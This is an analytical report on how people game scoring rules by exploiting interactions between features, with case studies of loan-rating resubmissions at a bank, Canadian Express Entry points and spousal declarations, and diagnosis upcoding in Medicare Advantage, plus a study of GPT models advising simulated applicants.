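Most mistakes came from spreading time too evenly across the features. With four features of unequal weight, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview, the most important feature, but participants spent only about four. Eighteen of the 24 spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. When the weights were similar, participants who made mistakes spent too much time on the feature with the lowest starting score.

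This study used an additive score, so it did not test whether people notice interactions. The habit of spreading effort might even help when a score rewards a pair of changes, because people would make both without knowing that the combination mattered.

### Repeated submissions at a bank

The best evidence on repeated submissions concerns bank employees who entered data for customers. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications that a bank rated using only hard information, meaning verifiable facts such as income and debts. They found that loan officers whose pay depended on loan volume still manipulated the ratings. An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013), describes the data and tests in detail.

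The data cover 242,011 applications to a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer typed in the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application with a rating worse than the cut-off. The officer could not override a rejection but could change the inputs and request another rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt, but one risk-management system stored all 442,255 attempts, which most officers did not know.

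Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their fixed salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one notch better, so officers gained most by getting an application past the cut-off. The main deterrent was that the bank later checked the documents for a random sample of loans.

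Officers might run more trials for weaker applicants simply because those applicants have more complicated finances. To separate this from manipulation, Berg and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Complicated finances should make the number of trials rise gradually as ratings get worse, but it jumped at the cut-off by roughly 30 to 40 percent in most of the models they fitted.

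In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without changing the officers' targets. The jump moved to the new cut-off:

| First rating | Average trials, cut-off at 14 | Average trials, cut-off at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 11 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 1.93 | 2.76 |
| 14 | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| 15 | 3.23 | 2.73 |

Applications with a first rating of 12 to 14 used to pass and now failed, so officers worked on them more. Those rated 15 or worse were now further from the cut-off, and officers mostly tried less with them. Over the whole period, about 16 percent of applications that failed on the first trial passed by the last one. Nearly all the improvement came from the part of the rating that used income, costs, assets and liabilities. The parts based on age, account history and the external credit score hardly changed.

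Extra trials predicted default among loans that only just passed, which they should not do if they were honest corrections of typing errors. Under the old cut-off, these loans had a final rating of 14, and 12.1 percent of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.1 percent of the rest. After the cut-off changed, the gap appeared at a rating of 11, where the figures were 10.1 and 7.8 percent. Loans rated 11 had passed comfortably under the old cut-off, and the gap there had been small enough to be chance.

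An increase of one standard deviation in the number of trials, from 1 to 2.63, was associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, after controlling for the customer, the loan and the officer. The average default rate was 2.5 percent. Defaults were also more common when the trials followed each other quickly and when officers had reduced the customer's recorded liabilities or costs. Officers could reduce these by leaving items out, whereas adding income or assets required documents.

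The gap in defaults appeared at the cut-off and moved when the cut-off did. Officers who ran many trials might have had riskier customers in ways that the controls missed, but that would not easily explain this pattern. The 2020 paper estimates that the officers' incentives cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. It also finds that low-performing officers manipulated more towards the end of the year.

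### Whether the officers found combinations

The study shows that officers kept changing inputs until applications passed, but it does not identify pairs of changes that worked only together. Its clearest example is a loan of €4,000 in May 2009. The officer first entered monthly income of €1,900 and liabilities of €23,000, and the system returned a rating of 12, one notch short of passing. Raising the income to €1,950 made no difference. Lowering the liabilities to €10,000 as well brought the rating to 11. The officer then tried liabilities of €19,000, which failed. After going back to €10,000, the officer booked the loan. The last four trials took less than two minutes.

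| | Liabilities €23,000 | Liabilities €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income €1,900 | Rating 12, rejected | Not tried |
| Income €1,950 | Rating 12, rejected | Rating 11, accepted |

The officer never tried the lower liabilities with the original income. Without that fourth result, nobody can calculate the mixed difference or tell whether the extra €50 of income was necessary.

The rating did contain an interaction between its raw inputs, because one of its two main financial ratios was (income − costs) / liabilities. For this customer, an extra €50 of income raises the ratio by 0.22 percentage points when liabilities are €23,000 and by 0.5 points when they are €10,000. But the lower liabilities alone would have raised the ratio from 3.6 to 8.2 percent, and the extra income brought it only to 8.7. The lower liabilities therefore probably accounted for most of the change in the rating.

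The analysis of defaults doesn't settle whether people exploit interactions either, because it has separate terms for changes in income, costs, assets and liabilities but none for two changes made together. The study is therefore strong evidence that people exploit manipulable features through repeated trials, but not that they exploit interactions between those features.

### Advice from intermediaries and AI systems

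Intermediaries can use what they learn from one customer's trials to help the next. During the study, the average loan officer at the bank ran 78.5 trials across 43 applications, about enough trials to test 12 changes individually and in every possible pair. The officers may have learned from experience, though they were not testing systematically. Loans from officers who had run more trials in the previous three months defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues suggest that experienced officers needed fewer attempts to get the rating they wanted.

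Other intermediaries advise people openly. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, expects the published score to give brokers new opportunities for advice. SCHUFA's partner bonify already offers tips for a better rating.

People can also ask a language model. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) had three OpenAI models advise 1,000 simulated people in each of five settings. The models received a description of the task and the person, but not the scoring rule, and decided how much effort the person should put into each feature. Xie and colleagues compared the results with a theoretical best response calculated from the rule. The table shows the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

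| Setting | Theoretical response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

The advice sometimes did better than the theoretical response because the advice called for more effort than the higher score was worth. In most settings it came fairly close, but for loans it achieved almost nothing. Most of the effort in the theoretical response for loans went into taking out more real-estate loans, which the fitted rule happened to favour. GPT-5 gave borrowers sensible advice to lower their debt, use less of their available credit and raise their income, but the rule hardly rewarded these changes.

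In one version of the loan simulation, a neural network determined who was truly creditworthy. Although GPT-5's advice had failed as manipulation, in this version it raised people's creditworthiness by 0.092 on average, compared with 0.025 for the theoretical response.

All the rules in this study were logistic, with no interactions on the log-odds scale, so it did not test whether language models can find pairs of features that interact. The loan result still suggests a limit, because the language models relied on general knowledge of what makes a good borrower, which doesn't include interactions that a scoring model has picked up by accident. A language model could find these much more easily if it could also submit trials, as security researchers' automated attack algorithms already do.

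### Other people's results

People who cannot run trials can look at other people's results. In the lender example, 10 percent of people have A, 10 percent have B and 1 percent have both. An applicant needs to see 29 results to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one person with A, and 299 to have the same chance of seeing at least one person with both. Even then, a single approval does not show that the pair was the reason. The applicant also needs to see otherwise similar people who had only A or only B and were rejected.

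Users can more easily learn which combinations of features raise a score when they pool their results. Before SCHUFA published its score, the OpenSCHUFA project asked the public to donate their data so it could reverse-engineer the formula. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) cites the project as a sign that hiding a rule leads people to try to learn it.

Most people see only a few results, and these are not a random sample. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this with records from Prosper, a lending platform whose users were linked in a social network. Each user learned the rule from the features and outcomes of people up to two links away. One user would have been approved without changing anything, but almost all of her neighbours had been rejected. She wrongly concluded that she needed to change her features, and was rejected because she did. Another user could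 have been approved by making changes that were worth making, but had few connections, overestimated how much effort they would take and did not try.

### The argument over secrecy

Organisations often keep their rules secret to prevent this kind of learning. German law allowed this for years. Earlier case law treated SCHUFA's algorithms and weights as trade secrets, according to a court judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's online legal database. vzbv points out that companies can no longer make blanket claims of trade secrecy and must disclose the decisive information in a dispute.

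Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. They also consider transparency desirable in itself and note that regulation sometimes requires it, but they accept that in some cases a classifier may need secrecy to perform well. Publishing a rule can make it perform worse, an effect that Björkegren and colleagues measured in a field experiment in Kenya.

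Ghalme and colleagues make a different objection, which is that secrecy can increase the designer's own error. They define the price of opacity as

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the rule and f̂ is what users believe it to be. The first term is the designer's error rate when users respond to their belief, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

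Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that everyone with a true score of 50 or more is qualified, and that anyone can manipulate their score upward by as much as 10 points. A designer who expects this sets the cut-off at 60. If the designer publishes the cut-off, all the qualified people pass and no one else does.

If the designer hides the cut-off and people believe it is 59 instead of 60, those who start between 50 and 59 raise their scores only to 59 and fail. Those between 59 and 60 see no need to raise theirs, so they fail too. The belief is wrong about only 1 percent of the population, but 10 percent are wrongly rejected, all of them qualified. If people instead believe the cut-off is 61, only those between 50 and 51 are wrongly rejected, because they think they can't reach 61.

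Ghalme and colleagues prove a general condition. Let E be the set of people whose final decision depends on whether they respond to the actual rule or to their belief. The price of opacity is positive whenever

P(E) > 2 × err(f, f).

For each person in E, exactly one of the two decisions is right. Secrecy can correct only the errors the published rule would have made, which affect at most err(f, f) of the population. If E is more than twice err(f, f), secrecy causes more errors than it corrects. In the example, E is 10 percent of the population and err(f, f) is zero.

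Secrecy can also help the designer. Suppose the cut-off in the example is 50, with no allowance for manipulation. If the designer publishes it, everyone between 40 and 50 manipulates their score to pass, so 10 percent of decisions are wrong. If the designer hides it and people believe it is 49, those people all fail, as they should, and no decisions are wrong. Ghalme and colleagues' warning mainly applies to a designer who raises the cut-off to allow for manipulation and then hides it, so that qualified people can't find out what they now have to do. A designer who knew exactly what users believed could allow for that too, but Ghalme and colleagues consider this less realistic.

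In their main experiment, Ghalme and colleagues trained a classifier on loan records from Prosper using Hardt and colleagues' method, which accounts for manipulation. When users had only a few examples to learn the rule from, keeping it secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points, and the classifier rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under a published rule. When each user had 4,096 examples, secrecy still raised the error rate by about 4 points.

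Ebrahimi and colleagues show that even when the rule is public, people who misjudge its weights can leave a firm worse off than people who manipulate perfectly. This happens when the mistakes keep out more qualified people than unqualified ones.

Neither result involves interactions, since the loan experiment used six features and a linear rule. If a model did have interactions, keeping it secret would probably widen the gap between occasional applicants and people who can run many trials. Someone who applies once is unlikely to discover which pair of features the model rewards, but a loan officer or broker who discovers it can use it for every later customer.

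An organisation can also publish only part of its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* gives an example in which two-thirds of people are qualified and the rest can imitate them by giving up three-quarters of what acceptance is worth. If the organisation publishes the full rule, the unqualified people imitate the qualified ones and a third of decisions are wrong. If it releases only enough to leave the unqualified people thinking that imitation has less than a three-in-four chance of success, they don't try it and every decision is right. To choose what to release, though, the organisation has to know what people already believe about the rule.

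## Combination points in Canadian immigration

Canada ranks skilled workers who want permanent residence using a public scoring system that gives extra points for particular pairs of qualifications. Candidates fill in a profile in an online system called Express Entry. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, scores each profile with its Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) and periodically invites the highest-ranked candidates to apply. The cut-off is the lowest score that earns an invitation, and it changes from round to round. *Canada Warns of Five-Year Ban for Using Fake Visa Documents* (2026) reports cut-offs of 516 and 523 for two rounds in August 2026, both limited to people with Canadian work experience.

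IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria* lists the full points table, in force since 3 November 2026. A candidate without a spouse can earn up to 110 points for age, 150 for education, 160 for English and French, and 150 for Canadian work experience or a job offer. A provincial nomination is worth 600 points, more than either August cut-off. The skill transferability section, which contains most of the combinations, offers up to another 100.

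### Points for pairs of qualifications

The skill transferability section rewards five pairs. These are the points for a candidate with a master's degree and at least three years of work abroad:

| Pair | Lower award | Higher award |
|---|---|---|
| Degree and language | 25 at level 7 | 50 at level 9 |
| Degree and Canadian experience | 25 for one year | 50 for two years |
| Foreign experience and language | 25 at level 7 | 50 at level 9 |
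| Foreign experience and Canadian experience | 25 for one year | 50 for two years |
| Trade certificate and language | 25 at level 5 | 50 at level 7 |

Language levels come from a national scale, and a candidate must reach the level in each of reading, writing, speaking and listening. A candidate whose only credential is a bachelor's degree gets 13 and 25 points for the education pairs instead of 25 and 50. One or two years of foreign experience earn the same reduced amounts.

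The legal text behind the score, IRCC's *Ministerial Instructions respecting the Express Entry system* (2025), applies caps in two stages. If the five rows of the table are P₁ to P₅, then

transferability points = min(100, min(50, P₁ + P₂) + min(50, P₃ + P₄) + P₅).

The two education pairs can therefore add at most 50 points together, the two foreign experience pairs at most 50 together, and the whole section at most 100.

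Schwartz (2021) writes in *Express Entry* that IRCC treats CRS factors as signs that a candidate can succeed in Canada. The name "skill transferability" suggests why some of them count in pairs. A degree or career from another country is presumably more useful in Canada to someone who speaks English or French well, or who has already worked there. An additive score would give the same points for the degree even if the candidate could not use it.

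### Why the fourth language ability is worth 58 points

For example, a single applicant might have a master's degree, three years of foreign work experience, no Canadian experience, and level 8 in all four abilities of their first official language. Each ability earns 23 points at level 8 and 31 at level 9.

| Abilities raised to level 9 | Language points | Combination points | Total | Gain from the last step |
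|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 50 | 142 | |
| One | 100 | 50 | 150 | 8 |
| Two | 108 | 50 | 158 | 8 |
| Three | 116 | 50 | 166 | 8 |
| Four | 124 | 100 | 224 | 58 |

The first three improvements add 8 points each. The fourth adds 58, because two combination awards each double from 25 to 50 points once every ability is at level 9. The total gain is 82 points, of which 50 come from interactions. If the first three improvements are treated as one change and the fourth as another, the mixed difference is 224 − 166 − 150 + 142 = 50.

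At age 29, the applicant's overall score would rise by 82 points, from 387 to 469, although the language table accounts for only 32 of them. Reaching level 10 would add just 3 more points per ability, so most of the gain comes from bringing the weakest ability up to level 9.

The same improvement, from level 8 to level 9 in all four abilities, earns other people fewer points. Someone with a bachelor's degree and two years of foreign experience gains 56 points, while someone with only a secondary diploma and no foreign experience gains 32.

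Canadian experience can also remove the incentive, because each factor is capped at 50 points. In the example, a year of work in Canada adds 25 points to each of the two factors and brings both to the cap. The next table shows the applicant's total points for language, combinations and length of Canadian experience.

| | No Canadian experience | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 8 in all abilities | 142 | 232 |
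| Level 9 in all abilities | 224 | 264 |

Better language skills add 82 points without the year in Canada and 32 with it. The mixed difference is 264 − 224 − 232 + 142 = −50. So language skills interact negatively with Canadian experience for this applicant, though they interact positively with education and foreign experience.

### Learning, retaking the test and faking the result

An applicant who studies until they reach level 9 is responding to an interaction but not exploiting it, because they have improved the skill that the score is meant to reward. IRCC wants people who can work in English or French, and the applicant can now do that better. The incentive may still be badly proportioned, since a small difference in one language ability can be worth 58 points.

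Delay can also lower a CRS score, because a single applicant loses 5 or 6 points with each birthday from 30 to 40. An applicant who gains 82 points from a year of study still ends up with a much higher score, but one who would gain only 8 might do better not to study.

Two other responses would earn the same points with less learning. An applicant close to level 9 in their weakest ability could keep retaking the test until they got a lucky result. Without the combination points, that result would be worth 8 points, so the interaction makes repeated attempts much more attractive. An applicant could also submit a fake result. A Federal Court judgment describes an officer who found no record of the English test score that an applicant named Kaur had reported. When the officer asked her to explain, Kaur sent a different test result and did not explain the first. The officer refused her application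 for misrepresentation, which barred her from Canada for five years. Kaur argued in court that the officer had searched for the wrong number.

Education is a less clear case than language. Suppose a single applicant has a bachelor's degree, level 9 in every language ability and no Canadian experience. Adding a one-year certificate raises their education points from 120 to 128 and their points for the combination of education and language from 25 to 50. The certificate is worth 33 points, 25 of them from the interaction. Without strong language skills or Canadian experience, it would be worth only 8. If the applicant learns something useful, earning the certificate is improvement. Choosing the easiest qualifying course is closer to manipulation, because the score counts the credential and not what the applicant learned.

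A candidate with level 7 in all four French abilities gets 25 additional points, or 50 if they also have level 5 in all four English abilities. A candidate who already speaks English that well but has never taken an English test can gain the other 25 points by taking one. This is not exploitation either, because the test gives IRCC better information about the candidate.

### How a spouse changes the score

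The CRS has separate points columns for candidates with and without a spouse or partner. IRCC counts a candidate as single if the spouse is not coming to Canada, or is already a citizen or permanent resident. The following figures are for a 29-year-old with a master's degree and level 9 in all four abilities:

| | Counted as single | With an accompanying spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 110 | 100 |
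| Education | 135 | 126 |
| Language | 124 | 116 |
| Core points | 369 | 342 |
| Spouse's own points | Not counted | 0 to 40 |
| Total | 369 | 342 to 382 |

The spouse's qualifications count only if the spouse comes to Canada. Whether the spouse comes also determines the weights on the candidate's own features, much as a borrower's group determines which credit scorecard a lender uses. The two columns differ by 27 points for this candidate, but by 17 for a 40-year-old with a bachelor's degree and language level 7.

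The 29-year-old would score 369 as a single person, and a spouse must contribute at least 27 points for the couple to match that. A spouse with a master's degree and level 9 in every language ability adds 30, for a total of 372. A spouse with a bachelor's degree and level 8 adds 20, for a total of 362, so that couple could gain 7 points by declaring that the spouse is staying behind.

More education, experience or language skill never lowers a CRS score, so candidates have no reason to hide any of these. An accompanying spouse can lower it, which gives some couples a reason to claim falsely that the spouse won't come to Canada. The system first scores a profile on the information the candidate provides, so a false declaration can raise the score immediately. According to guidance reproduced by Immigration.ca, an officer who later finds discrepancies between the profile and the application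 may have to decide whether the candidate misrepresented the facts.

### False declarations about a spouse

Some spouses stay behind, and candidates may then list them as non-accompanying. CIC News' *Immigrating as a couple through Express Entry* gives a thriving career abroad and family obligations as example reasons. Candidates who intend to settle in Canada with their spouse must not use this option, and those who do can face refusal and a five-year ban.

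Chaudhary Law, a law office, reports that IRCC was asked about the tactic and replied that separating a couple's applications merely to gain points is intentional misrepresentation under section 40(1)(a) of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, even if the candidate discloses the spouse. A candidate who later sponsors the spouse must explain why the spouse was genuinely not coming at the time and what has changed since.

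In practice, enforcement seems to be less severe. Immigration News Canada's *Canada Express Entry* (2025) reports that the declaration is lawful in itself and that findings of misrepresentation are uncommon. Officers more often send a procedural fairness letter, which sets out their concerns and typically gives the candidate 7 to 30 days to respond. A weak answer can lead to refusal. The letters tend to go to candidates whose spouse already lives and works in Canada. Officers can treat a shared address, a lease or a social media post as evidence that the couple plans to stay together.

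The site attributes the growth of the tactic to higher cut-offs and to lower immigration targets, which fell from 395,000 permanent residents for 2025 to 365,000 for 2027. Meurrens also writes in *Non-Accompanying Family Members and Express Entry* that the question of misrepresentation is arising more often. These accounts, from lawyers and a trade site, show that the incentive exists and that IRCC takes it seriously, but they give no count of false declarations or of people who have gained a place through them.

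Whether a problem with a spouse's documents justifies rejecting an application can depend on the cut-off. An officer rejected Mahnaz Hashemi Amiri's application because the assessment of her husband's foreign education was not issued for immigration purposes. The Federal Court (2022) found the rejection unreasonable because she had 370 points without his education, and the cut-off was 368. The case involved inadequate paperwork rather than a false declaration.

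### The trade in job offers

The best-documented fraud in the CRS involved a different part of the score, the 50 or 200 additional points that candidates used to receive for a qualifying job offer. In many cases the employer first had to obtain a labour market impact assessment, an official finding on whether the supply of workers in Canada justified hiring a foreign worker. Some people bought an assessment so that their job offer would qualify for the points.

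In December 2024 the government announced that it would stop awarding these points, and the change took effect on 25 March 2025. IRCC's *Canada takes action to reduce fraud in Express Entry system* (2024) describes the purpose as "removing the incentive to illegally buy or sell labour market impact assessments". *Canada removes bonus CRS points for arranged employment from Express Entry* (Shank and Rodrigues, 2025) reports that the change applied to everyone in the pool who had the points, so candidates with genuine job offers also lost 50 or 200 points. Candidates without offers kept their scores and moved up the ranking.

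IRCC added the job-offer bonus to a candidate's total whatever their education, experience or language level, so this fraud is not evidence that people exploited an interaction between features. A 200-point bonus for something that people can buy attracts fraud even in an additive score. IRCC also kept the skill transferability points when it removed the bonus. Its announcement doesn't say how many assessments were sold, so the size of the trade is unclear.

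### The 2026 redesign

IRCC had called the removal of job-offer points temporary, and on 3 November 2026 it brought them back in a different form. IRCC's *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026) lists attracting and retaining skilled workers who drive economic growth among the redesign's aims. A new labour market integration factor gives points for Canadian work experience or for a job offer in a high-wage occupation. Candidates who qualify for both get only the higher of the two, according to Gowling WLG's *Canada Announces Significant Changes To Express Entry, Effective Nov. 3, 2026* (2026).

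Experience earns points for its length and, after 12 months in a high-wage occupation, a further 20, 40 or 70. For a single candidate, one year of experience compares with a job offer as follows:

| Median wage of the occupation, relative to the national median | One year of experience | Job offer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.3 times | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| At least 1.5 times | 80 | 70 | 80 |
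| At least twice | 110 | 100 | 110 |

Like other either-or rules, this one creates a negative interaction. In the last row, the mixed difference is 110 − 110 − 100 + 0 = −100. Someone who has already worked for a year in one of these occupations gains nothing from a job offer in the same wage band, so they have no reason to buy one for the points.

Other candidates still gain points from a job offer. An offer in the top band is worth 100 points to a person with no Canadian experience and 60 to a person with one year in an ordinary job, whose points for this factor rise from 40 to 100. The maximum gain from an offer is now 100 points instead of 200, but the rule does not remove the incentive to invent one.

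A labour market impact assessment no longer earns points or priority, so applicants no longer have a reason to buy one to raise their CRS score. Officers now decide whether the offer itself is genuine. *New Express Entry Job Offers Must Pass 9 IRCC Checks* (Singh, 2026) reports that an offer must pass nine checks, and *Canada Changes Express Entry System, Lists What Skilled Immigrants Need to Know* (Yusuf, 2026) reports that officers can ask for more documents if they have doubts. According to *Canada updates job offer rules, removes LMIA requirement for express entry* (Legit.ng, 2026), the limit to high-wage occupations is also a safeguard because these jobs usually require credentials or experience that officers can check independently.

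IRCC changed the rules, but its online form still asks whether the employer has a positive assessment. IRCC's job-offer page, *Express Entry* (2024, updated October 2026), tells candidates without a positive assessment to answer yes and enter 00000 as the number. The field therefore no longer helps separate real offers from invented ones.

The wage bands depend on the occupation's official code and on national wage data, not on what the employer pays, so an employer cannot raise a candidate's score by promising a higher salary. Describing the job under a better-paid occupation could raise the score, by 50 points if the change moves the job from just below the lowest band to just inside it. Officers may find this harder to detect than a fake employer, because the job can be real even when the code is wrong.

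## Diagnosis scores in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. It pays private insurers more for patients with more recorded illnesses, and the insurers submit the records. Its scoring model deliberately includes interactions, adding extra for particular pairs of diseases and a further amount for patients with many conditions.

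### How the score sets the payment

People on Medicare can stay in the traditional programme, which mostly pays doctors and hospitals for each service, or join a private plan under Medicare Advantage. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that 55 percent of eligible people were in a private plan in 2025 and that the plans will receive a projected $615 billion in 2026.

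The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, pays each plan a monthly amount per enrollee. The plan bids what it needs to cover a person of average health, and CMS adjusts that amount by the enrollee's risk score. A score of 1 means average predicted cost, and 2 means twice that. Without this adjustment, plans would profit by enrolling healthy people and avoiding sick ones.

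CMS's *Risk Adjustment in Medicare Advantage* (2024) describes how the model developed. Until 1999 the government adjusted payments only for facts such as age and sex, which explained about 1 percent of the variation in individual costs. Adding the main diagnosis from a hospital stay in 2000 raised this to about 5.5 percent, but plans that kept patients out of hospital now seemed to have healthier patients and were paid less. Since 2004 the model has also counted diagnoses from outpatient visits. The first version to do so explained about 10 percent of the variation and gave plans many more diagnoses to record.

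The current model uses one year's diagnoses to predict the next year's costs. CMS sorts about 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories and pays for 115 of them. The score is a sum:

risk score = age and sex + conditions + disease interactions + number of conditions

Among closely related diseases, only the most serious counts towards the score. A heart attack adds 0.252 for an older person who lives at home and does not receive Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes), and unstable angina adds 0.240. Having both adds only 0.252, so the interaction is −0.240. This rule stops a plan from being paid twice for the same heart disease.

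CMS estimates separate disease weights for seven groups of patients, divided by age, disability, Medicaid status and whether they live in an institution. A patient's group therefore interacts with every condition whose weight differs between groups, as with the separate credit scorecards described earlier. CMS estimates all the weights from the records of patients in traditional Medicare, for whom it has complete spending data.

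### What one more diagnosis adds

The weights appear in CMS's *2024 Rate Announcement* (2023). In one example, a 76-year-old woman lives at home, does not receive Medicaid and never qualified for Medicare through a disability. She has diabetes, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), stage 3 kidney disease and morbid obesity. Her plan then records heart failure.

| Part of the score | Before | After |
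|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75 to 79 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Chronic lung disease | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| Stage 3 kidney disease | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Morbid obesity | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| Heart failure | | 0.360 |
| Heart failure and diabetes | | 0.112 |
| Heart failure and chronic lung disease | | 0.078 |
| Heart failure and kidney disease | | 0.176 |
| Five conditions | | 0.050 |
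| Total | 1.263 | 2.039 |

The new heart failure diagnosis adds 0.776 to her score, with 0.360 coming from its own weight, 0.366 from the three interactions and 0.050 from the count. Each point represents $10,402 a year, the average predicted cost in traditional Medicare, so her predicted annual cost rises by about $8,070. For a woman of the same age with no other conditions, heart failure would add only about $3,740.

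The plan's payment also depends on its bid and on two corrections. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the same weights for 2027. It divides scores by 1.079 to offset their general rise, then cuts them by 5.9 percent because plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. Together, these corrections reduce the 0.776 to about 0.68.

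Stage 3 kidney disease adds 0.127 to the score of most patients in this group, but 0.303 if the patient also has heart failure. The weight shown in the list of conditions is therefore less than half of what the diagnosis adds for a patient with heart failure.

The count makes every condition interact with every other. These are the amounts for the same group of patients:

| Number of conditions | Total added by the count | Added by the latest condition |
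|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.052 |
| 7 | 0.188 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.316 | 0.128 |
| 9 | 0.444 | 0.128 |
| 10 or more | 0.728 | 0.284 |

A tenth condition, whatever it is, therefore adds 0.284 to the score on top of its own weight. That addition is larger than the weight for diabetes. An eleventh condition adds only its own weight and the weights of any disease interactions it triggers.

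These extra amounts have a medical basis. CMS tested many pairs of diseases and kept those that made clinical sense and strongly predicted additional costs. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required an adjustment for the number of conditions. CMS starts the count at five because that was the lowest number with a positive and statistically significant effect. If the woman in the example really has heart failure, she will probably cost much more to treat, judging by traditional Medicare's records. Medicare overpays when a plan records the diagnosis but her care doesn't cost more.

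### What the designers foresaw

CMS follows ten principles when it decides how diagnoses should affect the score:

| | Principle |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each category should describe a clinically meaningful condition. |
| 2 | Categories should predict medical spending. |
| 3 | Categories that affect payment should contain enough patients for stable estimates. |
| 4 | Only the most severe form of a disease should count, while unrelated diseases add up. |
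| 5 | Vague codes should go into lower-paying categories, to encourage specific ones. |
| 6 | Recording more codes for the same condition should not raise the score. |
| 7 | Recording another diagnosis should not lower the score. |
| 8 | Rankings should be consistent: if A outranks B and B outranks C, A outranks C. |
| 9 | Every diagnosis code should belong to a category. |
| 10 | Diagnoses that leave much room for discretion or inappropriate coding should not raise payment. |

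The principles date from reports to Congress in 1999 and 2000, before the first model of the current type came into use. The designers therefore expected upcoding (recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to get a higher payment).

Under Principle 6, a plan gains nothing by submitting the same diabetes code twenty times or by adding a closely related code for the same illness. It can still gain by adding a code for a different illness, and Congress later made this more rewarding by requiring payments to account for the number of conditions a patient has.

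Principle 7 makes the model monotonic in diagnoses, so an extra diagnosis can never lower the score. If the data produce a negative weight for a condition, CMS sets it to zero. Plans therefore have no reason to hide an illness, unlike the job applicant in the earlier example, who did better by leaving out a degree. But only the effort of finding a diagnosis and the risk of a penalty for a false one discourage plans from adding more.

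Principle 10 is the most direct defence, and it covers deliberate and accidental differences in coding. But CMS follows only principles 7, 8 and 9 without exception, and makes trade-offs among the rest. A diagnosis that is easy to exaggerate may still help to predict costs, so leaving it out can make the model less accurate. None of the ten principles limits how much an interaction can add to a score.

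### How plans add diagnoses

CMS accepts a diagnosis only if it comes from a face-to-face visit with an approved type of provider and appears in the medical record. Each year's score uses only the previous year's diagnoses, so if nobody records a patient's lifelong illness one year, the plan loses the payment for it the next year.

Plans rely partly on chart reviews, in which an insurer or its contractor rereads medical records to find and submit diagnoses missing from the original claims. They also arrange home assessments, in which a clinician visits an enrollee, asks about symptoms and medicines, and records any conditions, whether or not treatment follows. These visits can help patients by uncovering untreated disease, but they can also produce diagnoses that affect only the plan's payment.

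A visit costs the insurer about the same whether it produces one diagnosis or five, so each diagnosis costs less when a patient has several. The insurer also knows the exact weights, because CMS publishes them along with software for calculating scores, and it can see from its own claims who already has diabetes, lung disease or kidney disease. It could look for heart failure first among people like the woman in the example, for whom the diagnosis is worth twice as much as usual. MedPAC's figures do not show whether insurers choose patients in this way.

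Higher scores alone are not evidence of fraud. Doctors in traditional Medicare have less reason to list every condition, because most of their pay depends on the services they provide. MedPAC lists more thorough recording by plans and fraudulent data among the causes of plans' higher scores, and explains that it is often impossible to tell the causes apart with the available data.

Even accurate codes can lead to overpayment. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a certain condition. Doctors record it for the 60 sickest, who each cost an extra $5,000, and miss it in the 40 with mild cases, who each cost an extra $1,000. The model learns a weight of about $5,000 for the condition. A plan with 100 similar patients that records every case then receives about $500,000 to cover $340,000 in extra costs.

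If the plan also gives the code to ten people who do not have the condition, it receives another $50,000 at no extra cost. An audit of medical records could catch those ten codes, but it would not recover the overpayment on the 40 mild cases, because the records support those diagnoses.

### A redesigned model

In 2024 CMS began replacing its V24 model with V28, which has applied in full since 2026. Under V28, 7,770 diagnosis codes count toward payment, down from 9,797 under V24, because CMS dropped 2,236 codes and added 209. The American Academy of Family Physicians describes a review of conditions that private plans recorded more often than traditional Medicare did. But CMS attributes only 75 of the removals to principle 10, and the other 2,161 to clinical changes it made when it rebuilt the categories around a newer coding system.

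The dropped codes include mild depression, depression in remission, and hardening of the aorta, which may lead only to monitoring or lifestyle advice. CMS chose them using clinical judgement and an analysis of costs and coding patterns. Some researchers instead choose features by simulating upcoding.

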